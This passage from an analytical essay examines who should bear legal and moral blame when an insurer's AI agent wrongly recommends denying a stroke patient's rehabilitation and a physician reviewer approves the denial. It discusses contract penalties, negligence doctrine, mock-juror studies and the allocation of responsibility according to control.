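A contract could also make a promise of human oversight believable by including a penalty for failure. Suppose a vendor offers the insurer an agent and its own physicians to check the results. The insurer can't easily tell whether those physicians are competent. If the vendor agrees to pay a large sum whenever the work fails, it has more reason to employ competent physicians, and a vendor without them would find the penalty expensive.

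Bauer models how large such a sum could be before courts refuse to enforce it. The model is about penalties that companies agree to in contracts, not fines on individual reviewers. It compares the penalty with the value of the work, and begins with the fact that clients can't prove every failure. To compensate the client on average, the penalty has to be at least this multiple of the work's value:

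required multiple = 1 ÷ (θ × (1 − s))

Here θ is the basic chance that the client can prove a failure, and s is the proportion by which that chance falls because the system that produced the work and the one that checks it use the same underlying model and so make some of the same mistakes. If θ is 80% and s is 40%, the client can prove 48% of failures, and the penalty has to be about 2.1 times the value of the work, or roughly $208,000 for work worth $100,000.

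The vendor must also be able to afford the penalty, and a court must be willing to enforce it. US courts generally enforce agreed damages only if they are reasonable in relation to the expected or actual loss, which corresponds to a multiple of 1 in the model. At that level the promise can't work unless clients can prove every failure. English courts are more permissive. Since a 2015 UK Supreme Court decision, they enforce a penalty unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects.

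Bauer assumes that an English court would accept the upkeep of human expertise as a legitimate interest, but only where the penalty that the market expects courts to enforce is large enough to make the promise work. The court would then enforce up to four times the value, a figure based on a case about default interest. Otherwise it would enforce only ordinary compensation. This makes the law depend partly on what people expect it to be:

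next expected multiple = 1 + 3 × F(m)

In this formula, m is the multiple that the market currently expects courts to enforce, and F(m) is the share of cases in which m is large enough. A multiple of 2 is large enough in about 46% of the model's cases, which raises the next expected multiple to about 2.4. A multiple of 1.6 is large enough in only about 8% of cases, which lowers the next expected multiple to about 1.2. Expectations that start above 1.77 climb to 4, and those that start below it fall to 1, where the penalty no longer shows that the vendor has capable reviewers.

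The vendor's finances affect the result because a penalty the vendor can't pay isn't credible. Insurers began to exclude generative AI from some professional cover in January 2026. In the model, if for three periods vendors can pay only 1.5 times the value of the work, expectations drop below the dividing line and don't recover when the insurance returns. They do recover if the shock lasts only one period.

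Bauer acknowledges that the result depends heavily on an assumption no court has tested. He chose the numbers to fit legal sources and earlier work instead of estimating them from a sample of contracts. He also runs a compliance firm. Companies may also be able to avoid the problem by drafting the payment as a price adjustment, which English penalty law doesn't restrict. The model has no variable for how carefully a physician reads a file, so it can't show how large a personal fine would make her more careful.

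### Negligence in four outcomes

A patient suing a professional for negligence usually has to show that the professional owed her a duty, fell below the standard of a reasonably careful colleague, and harmed her as a result. In the rehabilitation case, the agent recommends a denial. The recommendation can be right or wrong, and the physician can follow or reject it.

| Agent's recommendation to deny | Physician follows it | Physician rejects it |
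|---|---|---|
| Right: the patient doesn't qualify | The denial is correct. The patient has no negligence claim, even if the physician read nothing. | The insurer pays for a stay that the policy doesn't cover. The patient is unlikely to sue. |
| Wrong: the patient qualifies | The patient loses therapy and may have a claim. | The patient gets her therapy and never learns of the error. |

A claim is likely only if the recommendation is wrong and the physician follows it. The patient's lawyer would argue that a careful physician would have opened the record and found the day-five note. The insurer's lawyer would argue that specialists disagree about these cases, so a careful physician might have denied the request even after reading the note. If that is right, failing to read it didn't cause the denial. The patient must also show that going without the therapy left her worse off than the stroke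 alone would have.

A patient who sues a physician for reviewing her case on an insurer's behalf may lose because US courts disagree about whether the physician owes her a duty of care. The physician's licence may be at greater risk than his exposure to a lawsuit would suggest. In *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), an Arizona appeals court held that the state medical board could investigate an insurer's medical director for refusing to authorise gallbladder surgery, because the refusal was a medical decision.

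If the physician approves a correct denial without reading the file, nobody can sue her for negligence over it, even though she was just as careless as if the denial had been wrong. Negligence liability mostly depends on harm, so when the agent is usually right, nearly all careless approvals lead to no liability. A regulator or licensing board can act on the carelessness itself if it learns of it.

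A doctor who treats patients has different incentives. If the doctor rejects a correct recommendation and the patient suffers, the patient may have a claim, and the recommendation becomes evidence against the doctor. An insurer's physician who rejects a denial mostly costs her employer money, so the pressure to agree with the agent comes from her employer rather than from patients' lawsuits.

### What mock jurors decide

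In many US negligence cases, a jury decides whether a doctor was careful enough. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested how jurors might think about AI advice in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). They had a representative sample of 2,000 US adults each read one of four scenarios. In each scenario, an AI system recommended either standard or non-standard treatment, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient suffered harm. Participants then judged the physician's decision.

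Participants judged physicians who accepted advice to give standard treatment more favorably than those who rejected it. When the system recommended non-standard treatment, rejecting the advice and giving standard treatment did not protect physicians in the same way. Participants seemed to give weight both to accepting AI advice and to following normal practice, so physicians were safest when they did both.

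In a later experiment, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave 1,334 US adults a case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer and the patient had sued. Some participants read that the radiologist had used no AI, some that an AI system had also missed the problem, and others that an AI system had found it.

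For the brain bleed, about 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI. This fell to 50% when the AI system had also missed the bleed, though the drop could easily be chance, and rose to 73% when the system had found it. For lung cancer, about 64% sided with the patient when the system had missed the cancer and 79% when it had found it. Radiologists therefore got little protection from a system that made the same mistake, and people were clearly more likely to side against them when they had overruled a system that was right.

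Participants who knew how often the system was wrong were more likely to side with the radiologists. When a radiologist had overruled a brain bleed warning, the share siding with the patient fell from 73% to just under half if participants also learned how often the system's warnings were false alarms. The effect was weaker for lung cancer. A firm that records its agent's error rates could therefore help a reviewer explain in court why she disagreed with the agent.

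Participants in both studies read short written cases and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other. Neither study involved an insurer's reviewer. Still, if doctors believe that jurors think this way, they have a reason to follow an AI system's warnings even when they doubt them.

### Blame for errors a reviewer could not prevent

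Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) named the main objection to blaming reviewers. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who were used to the automation, suddenly had to take over in confusing conditions. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes. Fink's term "liability sponge" expresses the same worry about people who oversee AI systems.

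The physician with two buttons fits the description well. The insurer chose the agent, designed the half-page summary format and set the number of cases she reviews per hour. She mainly contributes a licence and a signature. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a firm that relies on such a person has designed its process to assign blame rather than to maintain control, and it should fix the error at the step where it arose. In the rehabilitation case, that step is the search of the hospital record.

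If the insurer can discipline a physician after each wrong denial and carry on as before, it has less reason to fix the search. Competent physicians may also refuse the job.

Defenders of personal responsibility reply that people check less carefully when nothing happens to them if they are wrong. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, gives this some support. In its experiment, students used an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Those who expected to justify their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer errors caused by trusting the aid. However, the students expected only to explain themselves, and they could see the instruments that contradicted the aid.

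The record on lawyers is less encouraging. Courts have punished invented citations since 2023, yet Liu and colleagues found more than 1,000 filings that contained them. The threat of punishment hasn't been enough to prevent these errors, even though a lawyer could find them by looking up the case. Sanctions may still have prevented many more such filings.

Holding reviewers personally responsible seems most useful when they have the time and information to find an error but might not bother to look. A lawyer with a finished brief and a legal database is usually in that position. The physician who sees only the summary lacks the information she needs, and a larger fine wouldn't give her access to the missing note.

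### Matching responsibility to control

According to Gaube and colleagues, effective oversight depends on whether an error is detectable, whether the overseer can identify it, and whether she can intervene effectively. These conditions are also a reasonable test of personal blame. If one of them is not met, the person who could have met it should answer for the failure. The table applies this test to different versions of the rehabilitation denial.

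| What went wrong | Who had control | Who should bear the blame |
|---|---|---|
| A software fault made the agent skip later notes, and the insurer had no way to detect it | The vendor | The vendor |
| The insurer told the agent to concentrate on the admission assessment | The insurer | The insurer and the executive in charge |
| The physician had two minutes and saw only a summary | The insurer | The insurer and the executive in charge |
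| The unread note was open beside the case file, and the physician had 12 minutes but approved the denial without reading it | The physician | The physician, with the insurer liable as her employer |
| The physician read both notes and made a defensible judgement that an appeal body later reversed | Nobody could have ruled out the disagreement | Nobody personally, but the insurer corrects the decision |

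The patient shouldn't have to work out which row applies, since she can't see the action log, the contract or the physician's schedule. The insurer should therefore answer to her in every case and then recover what it can from the vendor. Baum and colleagues provide a moral basis for this, arguing that whoever sets an agent to work must answer for what it does, regardless of fault, because they could have taken precautions beforehand. In practice, a regulator could require the insurer to correct the decision promptly and pay for the consequences, without first proving that anyone was careless.

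Insurers would dispute this allocation. They could argue that a licensed physician must use her own judgement, that they can't check every file she reviews, and that paying for errors even when they were not at fault would raise premiums. The first argument is fair when the physician had a real chance to find the error. The second is much weaker when the insurer set a two-minute limit on reviews. The cost is real, but patients already bear it when they lose therapy.

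Vendors would object to the first row. They don't choose the insurer's policies or staffing, and an insurer that skips testing could later claim it had no way to detect a fault. A contract that specifies who tests each new version would settle many of these disputes, at least between the two companies.

Until the physician has legal protection for refusing to approve denials, the insurer should carry most of the blame for those it gave her no time to review properly. Courts and professional bodies might object to excusing a signer who had too little time. LoDuca could hardly have defended himself by pleading a heavy workload, and a lawyer who can't check a brief shouldn't sign it. By the same principle, the physician should refuse to approve denials she can't review properly. That principle is sound for someone who can refuse safely, but an employed physician may lose her job, and California's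 governor vetoed the bill that would have protected workers who decline to rely on an AI system.
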